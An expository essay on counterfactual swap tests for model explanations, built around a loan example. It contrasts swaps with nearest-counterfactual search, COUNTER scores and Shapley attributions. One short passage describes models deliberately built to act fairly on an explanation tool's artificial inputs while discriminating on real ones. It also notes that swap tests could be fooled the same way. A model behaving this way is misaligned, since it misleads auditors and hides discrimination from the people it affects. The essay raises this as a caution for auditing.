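# Counterfactual tests for explanations: does changing a feature to its value in another input change the model's output?

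## What the test asks and where the idea comes from

A counterfactual test of an explanation checks a claim of the form "the model gave this output because of that feature of the input". The tester changes the feature, keeps the rest of the input the same, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. The procedure works on anything that turns inputs into outputs, from a bank's scoring rule to a large language model. The reasoning behind it comes from philosophy and law.

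*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) gives the example of a loan application. Alice is not male, has a job, and rents an apartment in the city center. The model accepts applicants who are employed and either male or property owners. Alice is neither male nor a property owner, so the model rejects her. We can add a second applicant, Bob, whom the model accepts.

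| Feature | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Male | no | yes |
| Employed | yes | yes |
| Owns property | no | yes |
| Lives in the center | yes | no |
| Model's output | reject | accept |

A clerk at the bank, who has both files but has never seen the rule, says that the model rejected Alice because she does not own property. Is the clerk right?

A model here is a function that takes the values of certain features and returns an output. A feature is a named part of the input that can take different values. Each of the four features in this example has two possible values, so there are sixteen possible applicants. The base input, x, is the input whose output someone wants to explain, in this case Alice's file. The reference input, r, in this case Bob's file, supplies the replacement value. A swap replaces one feature's value in x with its value in r and leaves the other features unchanged. Swapping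 ownership produces a third file, for a woman who has a job and an apartment in the center, like Alice, but owns property. The swap test consists of running the model on Alice's file and on this third file and comparing the outputs.

### Mill's method of difference

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this reasoning in the nineteenth century, in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*. If two cases agree in every circumstance except one, and the phenomenon occurs only in the case where that circumstance is present, then the circumstance is the cause of the phenomenon or an indispensable part of the cause. Mill thought we reason this way all the time. For example, we know that a gunshot killed a man because he was in full health a moment earlier and nothing else had changed.

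Mill says "an indispensable part of the cause" because A may have produced a only together with other circumstances. Owning property would get Alice her loan, but only because she also has a job; this model denies loans to unemployed property owners.

Mill requires two cases that differ in only one respect, but Alice and Bob differ in sex, ownership and address. Mill lets an investigator ignore differences already known to be immaterial. Address is immaterial under the rule, but the clerk hasn't read the rule and so doesn't know this. Even without address, Alice and Bob would still differ in sex and ownership.

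Mill held that nature very seldom offers two cases that match closely enough, and that the method of difference therefore belongs mainly to experiment, where an investigator takes a familiar state of things and introduces one definite change. His example is a bird taken from its cage and plunged at once into carbonic acid gas. A swap is an experiment of this sort. The clerk might have to search the archive for a long time to find a woman who matches Alice in everything but a title deed. It is much easier to write that woman's file and give it to the model. The control is also better than in Mill's example, because one can copy a file exactly and run the model on it as often as one likes.

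Two of Mill's cautions still apply to counterfactual tests. The first is that an effect sometimes comes from the means of making a change and not from the change itself. Someone who rewrites a sentence to alter an applicant's sex may also alter the sentence's length or tone. The second is that some properties cannot be separated. Iceland spar, a crystal, splits a ray of light in two, but no other substance resembles it in all but one property, so the method of difference cannot show which of its properties is responsible. Features of a model's input can be inseparable in much the same way.

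### The "but for" test

Lawyers make the same comparison when they ask whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in the tort and criminal law of English-speaking countries. It is appealing because it isolates whether the act changed the outcome, which people care about when they assign responsibility.

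In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the Supreme Court of the United States described the test this way: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The Court had to decide whether an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender has fired that person "because of" sex. It considered a man and a woman who work for the same employer, are both attracted to men, and differ in no other way that matters to the employer. If the employer fires the man for this attraction but keeps the woman, his sex is a but-for cause of his dismissal. In the vocabulary above, the man is the base input, the woman is the reference input, and sex is the one feature to swap.

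An outcome can have several but-for causes at once. The Court's example is a collision that happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn. Alice's rejection also has more than one but-for cause, since the model would have accepted her if she had either owned property or been male. So the clerk is right that the model rejected her because she does not own property, and a lawyer who says it rejected her because of her sex is right too. The Court also observed that people in conversation name the cause that seems most relevant and leave out the others. When somebody gives a one-line explanation of a model, as the clerk did, it may be true, but a listener will probably take it to be complete.

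Philosophers have tried to build a theory of causation on the same idea. David Hume wrote in 1748 that a cause is an object followed by another where, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He offered this as a restatement of his view that causes are regularly followed by their effects. David Lewis, in *Causation* (1973), pointed out that it is a different claim and treated it as a separate proposal. He held that one actual event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred without the other, and he defined "would" in terms of the possible worlds closest to the actual one. On his account, an event is a cause if a chain of such dependences leads from it to the effect, even if the effect would have happened anyway in some other way.

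The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that some forty years of discussion cast doubt on this proposal and every other simple analysis of its type. This matters less than one might expect for testing the clerk's claim, since the swap test needs only the notion of dependence, not a definition of causation. But part of the problem still applies. When two culpable people each do something that would have been enough to cause the harm, neither act was necessary, yet courts hold both people liable. Similarly, given Bob's job, being male and owning property would each have been enough to get him the loan.

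The words "but for" also don't specify what replaces the actual value, which matters unless the feature is yes-or-no and has only one alternative. Income, or a word in a prompt, could be changed in many ways, so "But for her income of 30,000, the model would have accepted her" has no clear meaning until someone says what she would have earned instead.

### Why this rather than that?

Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, shows how ordinary why-questions fill this gap. Many of them have the form "Why P rather than Q?", and changing Q, which Lipton calls the foil, can change the right answer. For example, a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the explanation for why the same famine happened in India rather than in other countries with the same drought is that the government had not built up reserves of food.

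The foil can be compatible with P. For example, one can ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late consequence of syphilis, even though both men could have had it. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains the contrast. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis but doesn't explain why he fell ill and Jones didn't. Lipton concludes that an answer should cite a cause in one case that has no counterpart in the other, and he himself draws the parallel with Mill's method.

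Suppose the clerk asks why the model rejected Alice rather than Bob. Employment can't explain the difference, since both applicants have jobs, which leaves sex, ownership and address. If the clerk had compared Alice with a man who has a job and rents, ownership would have been ruled out too. Choosing a reference input therefore plays the same role as choosing a foil in Lipton's account.

Lipton thinks that when we compare Smith with Jones, we are usually interested only in Smith. We would like to compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, but nobody can observe that world, so we use Jones as the best available substitute. With a model, this obstacle largely disappears, because we can change one entry in Alice's file and run the model on both versions. If we can rerun a model, we can check a but-for claim about it directly, whereas we have to infer a but-for claim about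 a famine or a car crash from indirect evidence.

The swap test doesn't fit Lipton's account perfectly, because his counterfactuals run backward. He asks what would have been different earlier in Smith's life if Smith had not fallen ill. Such questions are notoriously vague, and Lipton argues that foils help by holding fixed whatever the two cases share. A swap runs forward, from a changed input to the resulting output. The contrast between Alice and Bob therefore gives a list of candidate explanations, and swaps test them. Lipton leaves open what to say when two cases differ in several relevant ways, as Alice and Bob do.

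Philosophers still disagree about whether scientific explanations are contrastive. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes one view that all of them are, another that none genuinely is, and a third that the disagreement is merely linguistic. The swap test applies whichever view is right, as long as someone has made a claim about a feature and is willing to name an alternative value.

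### What kind of explanation is at stake

The clerk's sentence is a claim about what the output depends on. Liu and Lorini connect this sense of "explanation" with the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, for whom an explanation relates changes in one variable to changes in another. That is different from a description of how the model computes. The bank could implement its rule as a few lines of code, as a table with sixteen rows, or as a small neural network. The steps inside the machine would have little in common, and yet Alice's result would depend on her features in just the same way. (Researchers also swap values inside a network, and there the question becomes what the output depends on partway through the computation.)

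The test also doesn't explain how training gave the model its rule. The model may have learned it from old files in which loan officers trusted men without property but distrusted women without it. A regulator might care about that history more than anything else, but swapping feature values in Alice's file wouldn't reveal it.

A complete record of a computation may not be the best explanation of it, even though it leaves nothing out. Lipton gives an example in which his car is belching black smoke and God hands him a full deduction of the smoke from laws of nature and prior conditions. The deduction may be of little use, because many causes of the smoke are also causes of the engine's normal running, and removing one of them might only stop the engine. He needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, a full record of the model's work on Alice's file would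 include the step that checks whether she has a job, even though changing that entry would not help her.

### Why a plausible story needs a test

Unlike the clerk, someone might say that the model turned Alice down because of her address, since high rents in the center leave tenants there with little for repayments. That explanation is false because the rule ignores address, but it is sensible and fits both files. If owners in this city mostly live outside the center, it will keep fitting as more files come in, and address may predict the model's decisions rather well without influencing them.

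Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, discuss features like this, which never change the output when changed alone but may be correlated with a feature that does. Some popular methods for scoring feature importance give them credit. Not everyone considers this a mistake, since it can help an auditor notice that a model has picked up a stand-in for race. But the clerk's colleague made a claim about what the model did with Alice's address, so the relevant evidence is whether the output changes when her address does.

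People can also design models so that their explanations mislead. Kumar and colleagues report work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on a protected feature when given realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that a common explanation tool uses. The tool then produces an explanation that makes the model look fair. This is a good reason not to take an explanation on trust. The swap test could be fooled in the same way, because a swap can produce an input unlike any that a real applicant would submit, and a model built to deceive could treat that input differently.

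### Two questions

The clerk's claim was easy to assess because we could read the rule. With most models, we see only the outputs before and after the swap, so we need to be careful about what we conclude from a change or the lack of one.

To express "the output would have changed", a formal language has to describe inputs other than the actual one. Elementary logic is not enough, because its "if … then" sentences are true whenever the "if" part is false. Alice does not own property, so "if Alice owns property, the model accepts her" and "if Alice owns property, the model rejects her" both come out true. Modal logic can tell them apart by using possible situations, some closer to the actual one than others. Statisticians use potential outcomes, the values that a variable would take if one set other variables by hand.

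## One swap, step by step

Let f be the model, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the base input and r = (r₁, …, rₙ) the reference input. The input x[i := rᵢ] is x with feature i changed to rᵢ. The swap test computes f(x) and f(x[i := rᵢ]), and the swap is a flip if the two outputs differ.

*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same notation to define a "counterfactual cause". This cause pairs a feature with a new value, which in the swap test comes from the reference input.

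The definition assumes that f always gives the same answer for the same file. If a model's output is partly random, as a chatbot's usually is, a tester needs to run both inputs repeatedly to tell whether a difference comes from the swap or from chance.

### Classes and scores

When the output is a class, such as accept or reject, the swap either changes it or doesn't. Many models return a number instead, and the natural comparison is the difference f(x) − f(x[i := rᵢ]). A positive difference means that x scores higher with its own value than with the reference value. The formula also works for classes if we count acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. For example, giving Alice a property changes her rejection to an acceptance, so the difference is 0 − 1 = −1.

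Any change in the score proves that it depends on the feature. But a swap may move a credit score by only a hundredth of a point, which is too little to explain a rejection, so a score needs a threshold. The way the score is used often supplies one. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, remark that a loan applicant probably cares less about why her score has its exact value than about why it is below, say, 700. With a cutoff at 700, the output is again one of two classes.

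The cutoff also affects which features matter. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores 700 or more. An applicant at 600 might gain 90 points from a swap and still get no loan, while an applicant at 698 might gain only three points and get the loan. For this reason, *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) argues that explaining a prediction and explaining a decision are different tasks. The decision may also depend on more than the prediction. For example, a bank may lend to someone who is fairly likely to default if the interest rate is high enough. A tester should therefore first decide whether f is the scoring model or the whole system that makes the decision.

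If there is no natural cutoff, the tester has to choose the smallest difference that counts, preferably before seeing any results. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) varied features in 100 further examples from the same dataset, measured how much the output varied each time, and set the threshold at a level that only a fifth of those measurements exceeded. This kind of threshold picks out features that matter more than most, so some features will fall below it even in a model where every feature matters a lot.

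### Alice and Bob in both directions

The table gives every single swap between the two loan applicants. The model accepts people who are employed and either male or property owners.

| Feature | Alice (rejected) gets Bob's value | Output | Bob (accepted) gets Alice's value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | no → yes | accept: flip | yes → no | accept: no flip |
| Employed | yes → yes | reject: vacuous | yes → yes | accept: vacuous |
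| Owns property | no → yes | accept: flip | yes → no | accept: no flip |
| Lives in the center | yes → no | reject: no flip | no → yes | accept: no flip |

Alice's results for sex, ownership and address agree with what we already read off the rule.

Alice and Bob both have jobs, so swapping the employment value leaves the file unchanged, and the output would stay the same whatever rule the bank used. A vacuous swap like this gives no information about the model, so a tester should record the feature as untested rather than as having no effect.

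None of Bob's swaps with Alice changes the output, because his sex and his property ownership can each substitute for the other. But if we give Bob the employment status of a third applicant, Carl, who is unemployed, the model rejects him even though he still owns property. Employment is the only one of Bob's four features that would lose him the loan if it alone changed. Swaps with Alice can't show this because she is also employed, so someone who saw only the right-hand side of the table might wrongly conclude that no single feature was essential to Bob's loan.

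Giving Alice Carl's employment status doesn't change the output, because the model rejects her with or without a job. The two vacuous entries in the table look alike, but a different employment status would flip the output for only one of them. More swaps between Alice and Bob would not reveal this difference, because the table already covers all eight possible employed applicants (the two originals and six hybrids) and no unemployed ones.

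### What a flip proves

If the swap flips the output, then the output depends on the swapped feature at this input, because the two inputs differ only in that feature. Nothing we later learn about the model's internals or about other applicants could overturn this.

A single changed output can be enough to show bias. Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if an applicant who differed only in protected features, such as sex, would have received a different decision. Alice's rejection meets that definition if changing only her sex leads to an acceptance.

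The absence of a flip proves much less, only that one replacement value, combined with one set of other features, left the output unchanged. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, illustrate their method with a report on a bail decision for an unemployed 40-year-old man with two prior arrests. The model recommends against bail. It would still do so if he had one prior arrest, but not if he had none. Replacing his number of arrests with the value from a reference input therefore flips the output if that value is zero, but not if it is one.

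Even the step from two arrests to one can matter. With two arrests, the man would have to be 54 for the model to recommend release, but with one, 45 is old enough. So the same change that had no effect at 40 would make the model recommend release at 45.

A claim that a feature plays no role at all is a claim about every input. Liu and Lorini call a classifier definite with respect to a set of features if any two inputs that agree on those features get the same output. The loan model's rule shows that it is definite with respect to sex, employment and ownership, so address never matters. A tester who can't read the rule would have to compare eight pairs of applicants, each pair differing only in address, and Alice's address swap covers one of them. With twenty yes-or-no features, there would be 524,288 pairs.

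Changing a single feature often fails to change the output of real models, too. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) took 200 test cases from each of three datasets on income and credit. They picked the three features that popular importance scores ranked highest, then searched for inputs with a different output while letting only one of these features change. On a German credit dataset with twenty features, the search found fewer than half of the requested inputs, and often fewer than 30%, whichever of the three features it could change. It found nearly all of the requested inputs when it could change the other seventeen features together.

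The results were different on data from the lender LendingClub. The top feature there was the loan grade, the company's own summary of how likely repayment was, and changing the grade alone almost always changed the model's output when the search had to find just one input per case. These searches could try any value of the chosen feature, while a swap can use only the reference value, so a swap is no more likely to change the output.

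### One run, two readings

When the model accepts Alice's file with Bob's ownership status, we can say that not owning property was necessary for Alice's rejection, or that owning property is sufficient for acceptance, given the rest of Alice's file.

These are the same fact. Watson and colleagues quote the definitions that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causation, gave for the two notions. The probability that A is a necessary cause of B is the probability that B would not have happened without A, given that both did happen. The probability that A is a sufficient cause of B is the probability that B would have happened with A, given that neither did. Now put "does not own" and "rejected" into the first definition, and "owns" and "accepted" into the second. Both turn into the same expression:

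P(accepted if she owned | does not own, rejected)

For a fixed model and a complete file, this probability is either 0 or 1, and running the model once shows which. People who study causes in the world can't always get an exact value. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) cites examples from Pearl in which a causal network gives only a range for each of the two probabilities.

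Owning property is sufficient for Alice to get the loan because she has a job, but it wouldn't be for Carl's unemployed sister. Mothilal and colleagues use "sufficient" more strictly, for a value that secures the output whatever the other features are. They measure how close a value comes to this by the share of circumstances in which it produces the output. In the loan example, the model accepts four of the eight possible property owners, the ones with jobs, so ownership scores one half.

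We also can't learn from Alice's swap whether Bob needed his property. To find out, we have to run the swap in the other direction and take away Bob's property. He still gets the loan, and this result also has two readings: owning property was not necessary for his acceptance, and not owning it is not sufficient for rejection in his circumstances. We therefore need both runs to learn that the lack of property was necessary for Alice's rejection but would not be enough to get Bob rejected. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which deals with models that classify time series, also uses two interventions, one that removes the stretches of the series that an explanation points to and one that keeps only those stretches.

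Watson and colleagues point out that necessary and sufficient causes don't convert into each other the way logical conditions do. If A is a necessary condition for B, then B is a sufficient condition for A. Alice's lack of property was a necessary cause of her rejection, but the rejection didn't cause her to rent.

### Searching for the nearest different outcome

Many "counterfactual explanations" of models come from another procedure, which starts from the output that someone wants and looks for the smallest change to the input that would produce it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed an influential version. Their method looks for an input x′ that keeps the following sum small:

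λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ is from the original input. The method raises the weight λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. An applicant might learn from the result that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.

This is useful to someone who wants a different decision next time, but it is a poor test of the clerk's claim because the search chooses which features to change. Alice would be accepted if she were a man who rents or a woman who owns, each of which is one change away. A search that stops at the woman who owns won't show that changing Alice's sex would also change the decision. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

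Their own experiment shows how much the answer depends on the measure of distance. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and law school entrance exam score, then asked what would have to change for five students to receive an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search mostly changed the earlier grades, in one case to an impossible average of −1.6. When they divided each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies in the data, the search left all five grade averages unchanged and changed exam scores instead, along with race for the two Black students. A student could not have learned from this second set of answers whether earlier grades had counted.

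Rescaling makes the distances more sensible, but we still have to choose how to weigh one feature against another. As *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out, features rarely share a scale that would let us compare them directly. For example, there is no obvious number of exam points that equals a change of race.

One could ask for all the nearest inputs instead of one. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, show how to list them all, but warn that this takes a lot of computation and may be infeasible when features have infinitely many values. For Alice, the list would give "male or an owner", which is right. For Bob, it would contain only the loss of his job. The model would also reject him if he were female and owned no property, but that takes two changes, so it isn't among the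 nearest.

Still, the search finds something that no swap with Alice can, which is that the model's output for Bob depends on his job. It finds this because it can try values that Alice doesn't have.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary combine the two approaches by letting the search change only the feature in question. If the feature has a few separate values, they run the model on each. If it is continuous, they look for the smallest change that brings the input to the boundary between two classes. This search can show, for example, that the man would get bail at 54.

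### The cost in model runs

A single swap test takes two runs, one on x and one on x with the feature swapped. Testing all n features against the same reference takes at most n + 1 runs, because every comparison uses the same run on x. Vacuous swaps need no extra run, since they can be spotted by comparing the two files. Alice's half of the table therefore needs four runs, and the whole table needs eight.

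Testing a claim takes more runs when the claim covers a range of values. Bilodeau and colleagues consider testing whether any change of up to 5% in a feature would move the output by more than 1%. Their procedure tries values at random and reports an effect if any of them moves the output far enough. It never reports an effect that doesn't exist, but it can miss a real one, and more runs make that less likely. They assume that the output can't change faster than the input does. Under that assumption, their formula gives about five runs for a 90% chance of catching an effect of a single feature. For ten features that may all change at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs.

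## Choosing the reference, and whether attribution scores can replace the test

The clerk took the replacement values for Alice's swaps from Bob, but could have picked someone else. If the clerk had picked a woman who has a job and rents outside the center, no swap would have changed Alice's output, because the two women differ only in address. When x and r get different outputs, some combination of changes must flip the output, since changing every feature turns x into r, but when they get the same output, there may be no such combination.

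People who explain models have compared an input with one chosen case, a "neutral" blank, many cases, or a whole population, mostly to compute attribution scores. These scores are meant to measure how much each feature contributed to an output. Software produces them for every feature at once, so someone might infer the result of a swap from the scores without running the test.

### Whom to compare with

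Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that whoever wants the explanation should choose references that fit the question. If a grading program gives a student a B+, the student probably wants to know how the essay differs from those that got an A−. Comparing it with every essay in the pool would make that difference harder to see.

They show how much the choice of reference matters, using a loan-default model that turned down a borrower with a high income. Compared with all applicants, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all got attribution scores of 0.00. Compared with only accepted applicants, they got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the highest score in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11. The lender accepted only 15% of applications, so most of the applicants in the first comparison had also been rejected.

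Other methods use a neutral reference, meant to carry no information, such as an all-black image or an empty text. A neutral loan applicant is harder to define. An income of zero, for example, still carries information about income, and a bank would count it heavily against the applicant.

Using many references avoids depending on one odd case, but averaging over them can hide effects that point in opposite directions. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. On average over the references, the hour of the day contributed only 3 rentals, although it was the largest contributor in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some references and lowered it relative to others, so its contributions nearly canceled.

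A "population" can also mean every possible value with equal weight, whether or not anyone has it. In census data on income, over 90% of people have no capital gains. When Merrick and Taly drew reference values uniformly from the whole range, almost every reference had capital gains, and the feature scored −0.79 for a person who had none. With references drawn from the actual data, the score was −0.03.

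Kumar and colleagues add that a population average may be an output that nobody could get. If the model accepts 55% of applicants, the average output is 0.55, and "Why was Alice rejected rather than 55% accepted?" is a strange question.

### The average result of a swap

One can also run the swap test with many replacement values and average the results. Bertossi and colleagues call this average the COUNTER score:

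COUNTER(x, i) = f(x) − E[f(x[i := V])]

Here V is the value of feature i in a person drawn at random from those who match x in every other feature, and E is the average over such draws. Bertossi and colleagues count a denied loan as 1 and a granted loan as 0, so the score for a rejected applicant is the probability that she would get the loan if V replaced her own value of feature i.

Suppose half the population is male, a tenth own property, and all features are independent. If we give Alice a random sex, the model accepts her half the time, so sex scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If we give her a random ownership status, it accepts her one time in ten, so ownership scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Employment and address score 0.

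The rule treats being male and owning property alike, so the difference between 0.5 and 0.1 comes entirely from the population. In a city where nine in ten people own property, ownership would have a score of 0.9, even though the model and Alice's features are unchanged.

Bertossi and colleagues think an explanation should take the population into account. In their example, a bank denies a loan to a customer, also called Alice. A clerk searches through millions of earlier customers and finds one who got the loan and differed from Alice only in being born in Luxembourg. So changing Alice's birthplace to Luxembourg would flip the output. Bertossi and colleagues consider this a poor explanation, because the bank also turned down the vast majority of customers who differed from Alice only in birthplace. Birthplace therefore gets a very low COUNTER score, and the bank would offer Alice a different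 explanation.

That seems right if Alice wants to know what typically separates people like her from borrowers. But the low score isn't evidence that birthplace doesn't matter to the model. Changing her birthplace still flips the output, and if birthplace is a protected feature, that flip is enough to show bias, so an auditor might care a great deal about Luxembourg.

The clerk was also very lucky to find a match. Bertossi and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of a match when comparisons are limited to people in the records. With 30 features, ten possible values for each, and 10,000 records, suppose a new customer is drawn at random from all possible combinations. The chance that some record differs from the customer in at most one feature is below 10,000 × 301 / 10³⁰, or about 3 in 10²⁴. If up to nine features may differ, the bound rises only to about 2 in 10,000. Real customers resemble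 each other more than random combinations do, so matches will be more common, but with this many features most people will still have none.

The remedy is to construct files instead of looking for a matching person. One puts each value the feature has in the data into Alice's file, runs the model, and weights the result by how common the value is. This requires one run per value. It also ignores any connection between features, so some files may describe people who could not exist.

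Bertossi and colleagues tried this on a credit dataset with 23 features and compared it with an explanation built from the model's internal weights. For one high-risk applicant, two features about late payments ranked highest in that explanation. Changing either one alone would not have changed the label, but raising an outside agency's risk estimate from 61 to 81 would have, even though that estimate ranked lower.

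Bertossi (2020), in *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, recommends COUNTER as easier to compute than the Shapley-based scores described next. Its weakness is that it gives 0 whenever no single change can switch the output, as with Bob's sex and his ownership. (A related score, RESP, allows other features to change first.)

### Shapley values

The most popular attribution scores come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide what they earn together, given what each smaller group could have earned. In his solution, the players join one at a time in some order, and each gets the amount by which the group's earnings rise on joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. For n players, where v(S) is what the group S earns, it is

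φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all groups S that don't include player i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Under Shapley's rule, the players' shares always add up to the total. Players who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, and players who never contribute anything get nothing. If the players take part in two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in each. Shapley's rule is the only one with all of these properties, which is a large part of its appeal.

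To apply it to a model, we treat the features as players and the output as the earnings. Then v(S) has to be the output when only the features in S are "present", but most models can't run with features missing. Merrick and Taly's simplest solution is to take the missing values from one reference input, r. Let z(S) be the input that takes the features in S from x and all others from r. Then v(S) = f(z(S)) − f(r), which they call a single-reference game.

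For Alice with Bob as reference, we start from Bob's file and replace his entries with hers, one at a time, until the file is Alice's. If feature i comes last, the file just before that step is Alice's with Bob's entry for i, so the last step changes the output by f(x) − f(x[i := rᵢ]), which is what the swap test measures. Each feature comes last in 1/n of the possible orders, so with four features the swap has a weight of one quarter in the average. Kumar and colleagues likewise describe the effect of a single swap as just one of the contributions that a Shapley value averages.

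Alice and Bob both have jobs and the rule ignores address, so only the order of sex and ownership matters. In the table, 1 means acceptance and 0 means rejection.

| | Sex | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| **From Bob's file to Alice's** (output falls from 1 to 0) | | |
| Sex changes first | 0 | −1 |
| Ownership changes first | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley value for Alice | −½ | −½ |
| Swap difference for Alice | −1 (flip) | −1 (flip) |
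| **From Alice's file to Bob's** (output rises from 0 to 1) | | |
| Sex changes first | +1 | 0 |
| Ownership changes first | 0 | +1 |
| Shapley value for Bob | +½ | +½ |
| Swap difference for Bob | 0 (no flip) | 0 (no flip) |

Sex and ownership each get half the credit in both cases. But either swap alone would get Alice her loan, whereas Bob would still get his after either one. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which case they came from.

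This happens with any model, because every route from Bob's file to Alice's, taken backward, is a route from Alice's to Bob's. Exchanging x and r therefore changes only the signs of the scores, and you can't tell from a single-reference Shapley value what would change the output at x and what would change it at r. When only two of the differing features affect the output, as here, a feature's value is the average of its two swap differences, after reversing the sign of the difference at r.

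One advantage of the scores is that they add up to the total difference between Alice's and Bob's outputs. Alice's output is 1 lower than Bob's, but her swap differences add up to −2 and Bob's add up to 0, so swaps can't be used to divide one unit of credit among the features. Half each is a fair division between two features that have the same role in the rule, but it doesn't answer the clerk's question.

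People do read the scores as answers to that question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, interprets this family of Shapley values as showing how the prediction would change if one set a feature to its baseline value. Setting Bob's ownership status to Alice's doesn't change the prediction, yet ownership gets a score of one half.

Shapley values don't save computation, either. Three features differ between Alice and Bob, so an exact calculation needs the model's outputs for all eight mixtures of their files, which include the results of swapping each feature on its own. With 20 differing features there are over a million mixtures, so the software usually estimates the scores from a sample, while the swap test needs at most 21 runs.

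*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) also objects that the equal split ignores what the model does between the two inputs. It instead divides the change in each feature into small steps and treats each step as a player. That may help with income or age, but a yes-or-no feature can't be divided this way.

### From one reference to a population

SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley scores, uses a population as its reference. Merrick and Taly prove that a population score of this kind is the average of the single-reference scores over everyone in the population. (This is also how they get confidence intervals. With 100 references, the interval for the hour of the day in the bicycle example ran from −36 to 15.)

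We can work this out for the same population as before, half male and a tenth owners, assuming for simplicity that everyone has a job. Alice gets −0.475 for sex and −0.075 for ownership, fairly close to her COUNTER scores apart from the sign. Bob gets 0.225 for each feature, entirely from comparisons with women who rent, while his COUNTER score for each is 0. So averaging over a population doesn't remove the disagreement about Bob.

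Merrick and Taly's result doesn't hold for the version of SHAP that fills in missing features only from people who share the values already present. In their example, a moving company's model hires men and ignores lifting ability. Of the applicants, 10% are women who can't lift well, 40% are men who can't, and 50% are men who can. For a man who lifts well, this version gives sex and lifting 0.05 each, because every good lifter in the data is male, so learning that someone lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. The version that ignores this correlation when filling in missing features gives sex 0.10 and lifting 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* endorses earlier advice that authors state which Shapley value they computed, since at least four are in use.

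### When the same score goes with opposite behavior

A score can even have the opposite sign from the effect of raising the feature. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model g(x) = x₁ − x₂² and a person whose second feature is 4. For this person, raising the second feature always lowers the output. If the population's values for that feature are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of x₂² is 13 and the feature's Shapley value is 13 − 16 = −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12, for the same model and person.

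Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem extends to every scoring method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the reference population, or baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a baseline to x.

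They also need two assumptions about the setting. The first is that features vary continuously and the baseline contains some values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The second is that the possible models are varied enough to combine any behavior inside that range with straight-line behavior outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Suppose that income is the only feature, an applicant earns 50,000, and the baseline is an income of zero. Two models both output 0.5 for the applicant and 0.2 for the baseline, but between 40,000 and 60,000 one model's output rises with income and the other's falls. Completeness requires the score for income to be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both models, so the applicant can't tell from this score whether a raise would help or hurt. Adding more features doesn't change this, because both models can ignore them, and linearity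 then gives income the same score as before.

Models that behave the same near x can also have different scores. If we change only what a model does at an income of zero, the score changes, but the effect of a raise of a few thousand on the applicant's result stays the same. In general, for any behavior near x and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model that has both.

So no rule for reading the scores can reliably tell two such behaviors apart. The share of correct answers that a rule guarantees for models with one behavior and the share it guarantees for models with the other add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

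The theorem does not cover the loan example, whose features have only two values, or a swap to the reference's own value when that reference is the whole baseline. In the second case, the score equals the swap difference if there is only one feature. But when two features interact, the score and the swap difference can differ, as they do for Alice and Bob.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that attribution scores can have the wrong sign even for very simple models. For f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time for suitable baselines. This is one reply to the objection that a guarantee for every possible model is a lot to ask, and that trained models may be better behaved than ones built for a proof.

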